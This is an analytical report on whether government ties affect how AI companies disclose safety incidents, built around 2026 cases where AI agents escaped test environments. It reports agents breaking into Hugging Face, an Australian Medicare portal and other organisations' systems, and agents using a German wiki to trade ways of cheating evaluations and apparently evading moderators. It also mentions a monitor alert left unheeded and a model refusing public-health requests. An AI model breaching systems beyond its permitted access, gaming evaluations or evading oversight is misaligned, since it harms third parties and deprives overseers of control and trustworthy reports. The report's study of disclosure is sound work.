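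This is the most convincing evidence in the field that political connections change what a government does, but it is much weaker evidence about disclosure. The EPA opened as many investigations into connected companies as into others, so it was not ignoring them. Regulated emissions also did not differ between the two groups, which suggests that connected companies had not polluted more. Every company in the comparison had donated to someone, so the results don't show how companies that stay out of politics would fare.

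Donations may have this effect even if politicians don't intervene. In *Flexing Muscle*, a study of inspections at US nuclear plants, Gordon and Hafer (2005) proposed that political spending shows a regulator that a company is willing and able to fight. In their model, large donors comply with the rules less than small ones. A regulator with a limited budget might prefer to pursue a company that will settle quietly over one that will fight. If this happens at nuclear plants, a short list of recorded violations at a large donor's plant is poor evidence that the plant is safe.

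### The incidents that nobody counted

Failures that never became public are a problem for all these studies. Suppose two companies each report six incidents in a year, but one had six and the other had thirty. A researcher who counted reports would conclude that the companies were equally safe and equally open.

Yu and Yu acknowledged that they could study only detected frauds. If lobbying also kept some frauds hidden permanently, the true effect is larger than 117 days, because the longest concealments are missing from the average. They reduced the problem by studying large companies, which attract more attention from journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers.

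Researchers who study air pollution have data on both emissions and penalties, so they can tell whether a company with few fines pollutes little or was just lucky not to be fined more. For AI agents that leave their test environments, the nearest equivalent to emissions data is the developer's own activity logs, which outsiders can't search.

Light punishment also has an uncertain effect on disclosure. It may make a company careless, as Chaney and colleagues suspected, but a company that expects a friendly regulator to waive the fine also has less to lose by reporting an incident. Some self-reporting programmes offer reduced penalties for this reason. The results of Correia and of Heitz and colleagues are therefore compatible with connected companies telling regulators less, the same or more.

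### Contracts bring audits and connections bring protection

The studies might disagree because government ties can involve either procurement or patronage. In procurement, a government buys something and checks what it gets, so officials have a reason to demand records. In patronage, a politician does favours for a company that has helped or befriended them, which gives officials a reason to overlook its faults.

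| Study | Tie | Outcome measured | Companies with the tie had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuels | Procurement | Forecasts and speed of results | More forecasts, earlier results |
| *Government as Ally* | Procurement | Exaggerated earnings | Less exaggeration |
| Chaney and colleagues | Patronage | Swings in accruals | 12% larger swings |
| Yu and Yu | Patronage (lobbying) | Time until a fraud came out | 117 more days |
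| Correia | Patronage (donations and lobbying) | SEC enforcement | Fewer cases, lower penalties |
| Heese and colleagues | Patronage | SEC reviews of accounts | More reviews, on more issues |
| Heitz and colleagues | Patronage (donations) | Clean-air enforcement | Equal scrutiny, lower penalties |

The results mostly fit. Both procurement studies found better reporting, and four of the five patronage studies found worse accounts, slower detection or lighter punishment. Heese and colleagues instead found that connections brought more scrutiny.

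The two groups of studies measured different things, so their findings fit together less well than they appear to. Only Chaney and colleagues examined the quality of politically connected companies' reporting. The other four studies looked mainly at regulators or at how long frauds lasted. Contractors may also receive lighter punishment, or politically connected companies may also publish more forecasts. A fair test would measure the same outcome in companies with contracts, with connections and with both.

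Many companies have both government contracts and political connections. Lobbying is partly a way to win contracts, and *Government as Ally* offers tentative evidence that Chinese companies also build political connections after winning government business, especially if they are privately owned. A contract that first subjects a company to audits can later bring it political protection as well. Microsoft and Boeing sold heavily to the US government and had influence in Washington, so neither fits into only one category.

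Procurement can also give a company a reason to hide incidents. A contractor that breaks the rules risks a lawsuit, stricter terms or suspension from government work, according to *Government procurement and corporate environmental policies*. These threats encourage a contractor to behave well if officials can find out how it is behaving, but otherwise they discourage it from admitting an incident. Andrew Harris's account of Microsoft's unrepaired logon flaw fits this pattern.

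"Procurement" and "patronage" are useful labels for what a tie might bring, but access to records probably matters more to reporting than either. Samuels's results support this, since larger contracts improved reporting most where the government's checks were strictest.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

AI contracts may involve fewer checks than the contracts Samuels studied. US purchasing rules are lighter for commercial products, the kind that the general public also buys. Suppliers of these products generally don't have to follow the special cost accounting standards or hand over detailed cost data. A standard subscription to ChatGPT or Claude seems to qualify as a commercial product. When OpenAI charged federal agencies $1 for a year's access, the government also had little spending to audit. Models adapted for military use may get closer scrutiny.

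The contracts may also be too small to change how a company reports. Samuels looked only at new contractors whose awards totalled at least 0.5 per cent of sales, in order to find companies whose reporting might visibly change. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement is worth about 0.15 per cent of its recent revenue, so it would have fallen below that cut-off.

Even a strict cost audit would not reveal that an agent had broken into a website. The Pentagon's contract papers also provide for companies to brief officials on how their models perform, which is more relevant to safety incidents. A contract that gave officials access to a developer's incident logs would resemble the arrangements that improved reporting in Samuels's study, although only the government might benefit.

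The patronage studies apply more easily to AI companies in one respect, since these companies also lobby and cultivate politicians. But the studies measured penalties under established laws, enforced by agencies with long records of past cases. Regulators have had little time to build such a record on AI incidents, so nobody can yet say whether well-connected developers receive smaller fines than others.

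The small number of companies is a harder problem. Suppose AI developers took 60 days on average to disclose an incident, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 40 days. Suppose also that government ties added 20 per cent to the delay, roughly the raw difference that Yu and Yu found for fraud. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 175 incidents from companies with ties and 175 from companies without. The leading American developers all have ties, so none of them can supply incidents for the second group. The same managers and lawyers handle a company's incidents, so several incidents from one company also provide less evidence than the same number from different companies.

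A more practical approach is to follow a single company as its ties change, as Samuels did with new contractors. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in 2026 is one such case. If the tie had been keeping Anthropic quiet, it should have disclosed incidents sooner after the break, relative to rivals that kept their defence work, whereas if contracts encourage openness, it should have taken longer. But other things changed that year, including the models' abilities and the number of people investigating them. Anthropic was also preparing for a stock market listing, which gave it new reasons to be careful about what it published.

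## What did AI companies disclose in the agent incidents of 2026?

To compare companies with different government ties, a researcher needs similar incidents with reliable dates. The comparison can start with eight incidents from 2026, all of them containment failures rather than misuse. A dash in the table means a date is missing.

| Incident (developer) | When it happened | Company knew by | Victim heard | A government heard | Public heard | What prompted publication |
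|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 21 July | Found it itself, mid-July | — | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's notice |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | — | — | — | — | After 21 July | Anthropic's search of its records |
| One company (Meta) | — | — | — | — | About a week after Anthropic | Possibly Anthropic's disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute test (Anthropic, OpenAI) | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | — | Ran the test itself | 4 August | The institute's report |
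| German wiki (OpenAI) | About two months, including June | Weeks before 4 September, according to staff | — | By 7 September | 4 September from outsiders, 5 September from OpenAI | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Three companies (Google) | May | — | — | — | By 30 September | A newspaper's inquiry |
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 19 June | 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister's announcement |
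| US government websites (OpenAI) | — | — | — | — | 25 September | OpenAI's review of old activity |

In five of the eight cases, an outsider had made the incident public or was asking about it before the developer commented publicly. The exceptions are the Anthropic, Meta and US government website cases, and in the last of these an outside laboratory published related findings on the same day.

### Hugging Face and the August report

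Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face published the disclosure while it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected its customers' data. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

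OpenAI took only five days to disclose the incident, but by then it had little to gain from silence. The victim had made the attack public and was investigating it, so exposure was likely. A company in that position would probably disclose the incident regardless of its government ties.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is more informative, because it includes facts that outsiders would have struggled to find. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) summarises the report. The earliest relevant activity occurred on 8 May, and by 26 May agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the public internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of the activity that month and disallowed internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged further trouble, but OpenAI let the run continue until an internal service failed on 4 July.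 OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

This account is unflattering, since OpenAI had warnings from its own staff and monitor before anyone outside the company was harmed. OpenAI also called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as of security. That is a more serious admission than blaming a badly configured test, because a company can fix a test without changing the model. OpenAI did offer some reassurance, saying that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for public ChatGPT.

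OpenAI was under official pressure when it published its technical report. Senators and two members of the House of Representatives had written to the company. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general asked for more details, and on 24 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The subpoena probably did not prompt the report, which came out two days later and was too long to write in that time, but the earlier letters may have. In this case, governments that could investigate OpenAI seem to have made it more open, or at least did not make it less open.

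OpenAI kept tighter control over the outside review. It invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the researchers a few days in its offices. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups need the developer's goodwill to get access again, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

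These objections are fair, and limiting the review to one week made OpenAI's account harder to check. But OpenAI's own report also covered the events of May and June, which fell outside that week and were among the most embarrassing of the affair.

The New York Times has also reported that staff warnings were ignored. Ignoring a warning is different from hiding an incident, but it can also keep information off the public record, because a company that doesn't follow up a warning has less to disclose. Nothing in Otto's account connects the decision to let the June run continue with a government contract or permit. Researchers wanted their results, which is enough to explain why a run might continue after an alert.

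OpenAI's August report described in detail an incident that was already widely known, but omitted two that few people knew about. By 26 August, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and some employees knew about the German wiki. OpenAI had not publicly mentioned either.

### Silence without a government victim

OpenAI's agents used the German wiki as a message board for about two months, swapping ways to cheat on evaluations. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The outside researchers who found the posts noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. They took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

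Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but by Nolan's account this didn't address the accusation, because the employees had complained about executives. OpenAI also said that it considered the incident similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

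This case is a problem for the thesis that government ties keep companies quiet. The site belonged to a small community of programmers, no government had bought anything from it or approved it, and OpenAI still did not disclose the incident. Ordinary commercial motives would explain its silence. OpenAI was releasing Astra, a model that its own researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and a story about agents hiding from human moderators would have come at a bad time. The thesis could still hold if any embarrassing incident might upset the US government, whoever the victim was, but it would then be almost impossible to test, because every American developer has some dealings with that government.

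After the Hugging Face attack, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, Democratic members of the US House, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI did send an incident report about the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived.

If OpenAI's report reached the European Commission before 4 September, the company told a foreign regulator about an incident while hiding it from legislators in its own country. If the report arrived later, the Commission could already have read its contents in the news. Either way, European rules may have required the report, whereas two House members from the minority party had no power to compel an answer. The difference is more consistent with the influence of legal power than with that of commercial ties, since OpenAI had far more to gain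 or lose in Washington than in Brussels.

### The Medicare email

The Medicare case is the best documented of the eight because the victim was a government that later published records of it. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used them to reconstruct what happened.

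On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's email about the breach reached Services Australia's tip-off inbox on 10 September.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. Staff found it during a daily check at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September. They began testing the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

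The Australian government was not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a telephone call with Sam Altman. Both men were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, where it was 23 September (24 September in Australia).

By Australian dates, 97 days passed between the breach and the announcement. OpenAI recorded the incident up to 54 days after the breach and emailed the government 29 days later. The government then had the email for 14 days before the announcement. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long is fair for the 29 days, but his own government, whose staff were also worried about who would announce first, was responsible for part of the delay.

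OpenAI reported the break-in at one of Gallagher's agencies through the public inbox, although it could easily have reached someone more senior. A year earlier, it had asked for a meeting between Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, and Gallagher, then finance minister. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* lists the meeting for 19 September 2025, to discuss AI projects and possible investments. In December 2025, the company launched a national programme to support data centres, training and AI companies in Australia (OpenAI, 2025). By the time of the breach, it had dealt with the Australian government for months.

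Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's website normally write to the address its owner advertises, and OpenAI's security team may have followed this custom without involving colleagues who dealt with ministers. Alternatively, someone may have chosen the channel least likely to cause a fuss. Custom seems the likelier explanation, because the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which would be odd if the company hoped nobody would follow up. Messages showing when Kwon's staff learned of the breach would settle the matter.

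Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI's contacts with ministers did not help the Australian government learn of the breach sooner. This counts against the claim that government ties make companies more open. It only weakly supports the claim that ties silence them, because OpenAI told the victim at a time when no outsider appears to have been close to finding the breach.

The email also made the incident sound less serious than OpenAI later admitted. It called the incident a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that let a user into a system). Eighteen days later, OpenAI publicly said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

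OpenAI may have found more as its review went on, or its staff may have used "credentials" in a narrower sense in the email. But the difference mattered to Services Australia, because an agency that thinks its passwords are safe has less reason to change them. The difference also weakens OpenAI's explanation for the delay. The company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but the account it sent after 29 days was incomplete on a basic point. In July, Hugging Face had warned people before it finished its assessment.

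On 28 September, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that "we also should have handled our response better". Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company sent Kwon to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he was contrite and described new measures to prevent a repeat, while Altman stayed away. Kwon had also been leading OpenAI's negotiations over partnerships with national governments. His dual role shows that OpenAI treated the aftermath as a matter of government relations, though it doesn't show that he influenced the timing of the email.

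There are also reasons to doubt the government's account. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a service that needed no login. The agent might therefore have been following the site's own instructions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense.

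OpenAI's later statement that its model ran commands and retrieved credentials makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, but neither OpenAI nor the ministry has published the agent's activity logs, which would show who has been more candid. A ministry would rather be seen as the victim of a capable AI system than admit it left its own systems open, and OpenAI would rather not describe its model's behaviour more fully than it must.

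### Four Australian agencies, three dates

By mid-August, OpenAI's search of its old records had found the Medicare breach and activity at three other Australian bodies, according to Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. All four cases involved the same company, country and review, so OpenAI's general relationship with Australia can't explain why some agencies heard earlier than others.

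OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Australian public learned of the Medicare incident. OpenAI gave these dates in a statement summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Counting from 12 August, the first two agencies waited about four weeks, the third about five and the fourth about six.

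The order broadly follows how serious OpenAI thought each case was. At Services Australia, its model had gained non-public access, and in Victoria, its agents had used an exposed access key. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the data its agents retrieved appeared to be public, and OpenAI said the case fell below its disclosure thresholds, which it did not explain. The agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, so a failed break-in evidently didn't meet the thresholds by itself.

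OpenAI's government contracts don't explain well the order in which it notified the agencies. Its two known contracts were with federal bodies, yet a Victorian state department heard on the same day as Services Australia, and a federal institute heard last. This is a weak test, because the contracts were tiny and none of these agencies had signed them. But the order suggests that OpenAI's staff ranked the cases by severity and then departed from that ranking because of publicity, since OpenAI notified the institute only after the Medicare breach had become news.

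### Three clients of one testing company

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google come closest to allowing a comparison between companies. All three had hired Irregular, a start-up that tests the security of AI models, and each had a model escape a test and break into another organisation's systems. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes what each company disclosed.

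Anthropic made the first disclosure, reporting that its models had hacked three organisations. About a week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's case involved a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

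The order in which the companies disclosed fits the thesis that government ties silence them. Google, which disclosed last, had received a Pentagon agreement in July 2025 and was still on good terms with the department. Anthropic had also received one, but the department had since designated it a supply-chain risk, so it had less government business left to protect. Meta was not part of the July 2025 agreements.

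Three companies are far too few to establish this, however. If the order were random, Google would come last one time in three. OpenAI also had a Pentagon agreement, and it disclosed one incident five days after the victim's notice but stayed silent about another for several weeks, so a Pentagon tie doesn't always lead to the same behaviour.

The comparison also lacks an essential fact, which is when Google and Meta learned of their incidents. If Google learned of the May intrusions only when the newspaper called, it had not looked for them, but it had not withheld them either. If its security staff had known since May, its delay would be the longest in the table. The dates on which Google and Meta first recorded their incidents and told the affected organisations would test the thesis better than more detail about the intrusions.

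Irregular's role is a simpler explanation of why these disclosures came close together. A shared fault in the testing arrangements could affect several clients at once, and when Anthropic described it, the other clients knew where to look. Staying silent also became riskier, because outsiders could now guess that other companies using Irregular had similar incidents, and Irregular's staff, who worked for all of them, knew about more than one incident. Meta's prompt admission fits this explanation well, but Google's silence fits only if Google thought its earlier incidents would stay hidden or had not yet found them.

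### Who heard first?

As far as the dates show, OpenAI did not tell governments sooner than private companies. It informed JFrog, which made software OpenAI used internally, about a flaw in that software on or soon after 4 July, about a week after OpenAI's monitor flagged the problem. It informed Services Australia 29 days after OpenAI's internal record. But OpenAI depended on JFrog's software and needed it fixed, whereas the flaw in an Australian website did not harm OpenAI.

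A fairer comparison would use private organisations identified in August by the same review. If OpenAI told a business within a few days but took a month to tell Services Australia, the difference would need explaining. OpenAI has said that it was looking for affected organisations of every kind in the review, so its files should include private ones.

The US and Australian governments are easier to compare because OpenAI disclosed similar low-level incidents involving both. On 25 September, it said its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites. The agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. OpenAI said much the same about the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which it had notified the day before.

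OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was potentially worth more than 2,000 times as much as its two Australian contracts, yet news of these similar incidents came out within about a day of each other. American agencies may have been told privately before then, which would show that the US government got better treatment. The public dates suggest that Albanese's announcement prompted the news of both incidents.

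OpenAI disclosed the American cases four days before it joined the White House Accord, a particularly inconvenient time for an embarrassing story about federal websites. But outsiders again had findings of their own. The day OpenAI made its disclosure, Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. If OpenAI knew this report was coming, its disclosure was less voluntary than it looked.

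The UK AI Security Institute's July test is the only one of the eight cases in which a government clearly knew about an incident before the developer did. The institute had the evidence from the test, which included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and published its findings the day after telling OpenAI. The Australian government could not act until it received an email, and it then took two weeks to tell the public.

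### Other reasons for the delays

OpenAI's strongest excuse is the size of the search. Its review covered billions of runs, and Axios reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. Checking 20,000 incidents at an hour each would take 50 full-time people ten weeks. Any company would be slow to sort serious cases from harmless ones at that scale, whatever its ties to governments.

The search can explain most of the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. It explains the next 29 days less well, because by then OpenAI had found the incident and knew whose website it was. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, including a weekend. This was easier for the agency because it owned the system and knew exactly where to look, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August while it continued investigating.

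Legal risk may explain part of that gap. Between the internal record of 12 August and the email of 10 September, Alabama issued its subpoena, and 15 state attorneys general were already waiting for answers. Anything OpenAI wrote to a foreign government could be used as evidence against it, and Australia did consider criminal charges once it knew about the breach. A careful lawyer would have wanted to check every sentence of the email, though it's hard to see how that check could have missed the credentials.

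Legal risk is hard to separate from government ties, because governments that can prosecute a company can often also buy from it. But facing punishment is a different risk from losing business. In the Medicare case, the contracts were worth a trivial $75,000, while a criminal investigation could have damaged OpenAI in every country where it operated. If a government tie did delay the email, fear of punishment is therefore a more likely reason than fear of losing the contracts.

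Pressure to match a rival's admission pushed the other way, toward disclosure. After OpenAI's admission on 21 July, customers and reporters could ask every developer whether its models had done the same. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found, and Meta followed. This resembles the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which each disclosure makes continued silence look worse. But the unravelling was incomplete, because OpenAI still said nothing in public about the wiki or Medicare after its July admission, and Google said nothing until a newspaper asked. Outsiders could not tell what either company already knew, so silence hurt the companies less than the theory predicts.

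Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to be open. A company that hides a serious incident from investors risks lawsuits when the news comes out, so it may prefer to disclose the incident before the sale. It also has a reason to play down bad news, since worried investors pay less for shares. Anthropic's admission fits the motive to disclose, but the company could have acted on both motives by disclosing the incident early and describing it mildly.

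Anthropic's broken relationship with the Pentagon is therefore of limited use as a test of the thesis. The company disclosed its 2026 incidents after the break, as the thesis would predict, but also after OpenAI's admission and during preparations for the share sale. Its best-documented disclosure before the break, the espionage report of November 2025, concerned misuse by outsiders, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's own models carried out the intrusions. That alone could explain a difference in how quickly the company disclosed the two. A much better comparison would be a containment failure that Anthropic discovered before the Pentagon dispute, with the dates on which it told the victim and the public.

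## Do governments reward or punish AI companies over safety?

Government ties would keep AI companies quiet about safety incidents only if officials punished companies for having incidents or for disclosing them. The US government does punish AI companies for some things, and its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the most severe example. Whether that treatment discourages disclosure depends on what the government was punishing.

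A government can punish a supplier for restricting how officials use its product, for having a safety incident or for disclosing one. In the earlier example, a company with no government tie expected to lose $20 million by disclosing an incident and $24 million by hiding it. The table below adds a penalty with an expected cost of $20 million and keeps the 40 per cent chance that a hidden incident comes out. All costs are in millions of dollars.

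| What the government punishes | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a customer | 20 | 24 | Disclose |
| Having an incident | 40 | 32 | Stay silent |
| Disclosing an incident | 40 | 24 | Stay silent |

Punishing disclosure silences companies more easily than punishing incidents, because a company that hides an incident avoids the penalty for disclosure but may still pay the one for the incident. In the example, an expected penalty of just over $4 million for disclosing is enough to keep a company silent, compared with about $6.7 million for the incident itself. A penalty for restricting a customer doesn't affect this calculation unless companies take it as a warning about other kinds of behaviour.

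### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years and gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance.

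In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude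 without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any business that worked with the military from commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded the company from supplying national security systems. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

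### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. He also objected to terms that constrained the military more than the law did. In a later declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. However, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

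Parts of this argument are strong. A commander can't wait for a software company's permission in the middle of an attack, and in a democracy elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

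The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into a model before delivering it. Officials test each model before using it, but tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so a buyer has to trust any developer to some extent. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden.

### Two courts, two answers

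Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model after the military had installed it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". By April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. The email and these discussions suggest that officials did not really fear sabotage.

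Lin concluded that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech because it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo supported her conclusion, since he had complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin rejected this because no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. But she agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

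The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust in its supplier could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

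On 25 September the same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that Hegseth had not violated the law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Within a month, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about closely related decisions.

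On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

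Neither court treated the designation as punishment for a safety incident. The Pentagon designated Anthropic in March and reaffirmed the decision in June, before the company disclosed its models' intrusions in the summer of 2026, so the designation couldn't have been a response to them.

In his statement of 26 February, however, Amodei came close to a safety disclosure when he said that some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". If Lin is right about the government's motive, a supplier takes a risk when it tells the public that its model is unfit for a job the Pentagon wants done. A supplier that reported a model's failure during a military operation would be making much the same point at a more sensitive time.

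### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on classified military networks on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for "all lawful uses" too. OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. It also says it asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

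If OpenAI did win limits like these, the Pentagon accepted from one company roughly what it had refused another. This would suggest that officials objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its public campaign for them. But the agreement as drafted allows any use the government considers legal, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On that reading, OpenAI won the contract by making a concession that Anthropic refused to make. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he doubted OpenAI's account of the contract. Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

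In September 2026 the outlet published contract papers that the Pentagon had released in its lawsuit. In an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, officials described models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom refuse requests. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an amendment with the same number.

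OpenAI denied agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early draft, and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. However, the outlet had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft.

The government changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesperson finally said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether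 it appeared in an earlier one.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators exchange drafts and officials sometimes release the wrong papers. Publishing the final clause would settle the matter and is unlikely to reveal a military secret, because the disputed version is already public. The Intercept is in a legal dispute with OpenAI over copyright, but the outlet's opinion of the company has no bearing on the government's reversals.

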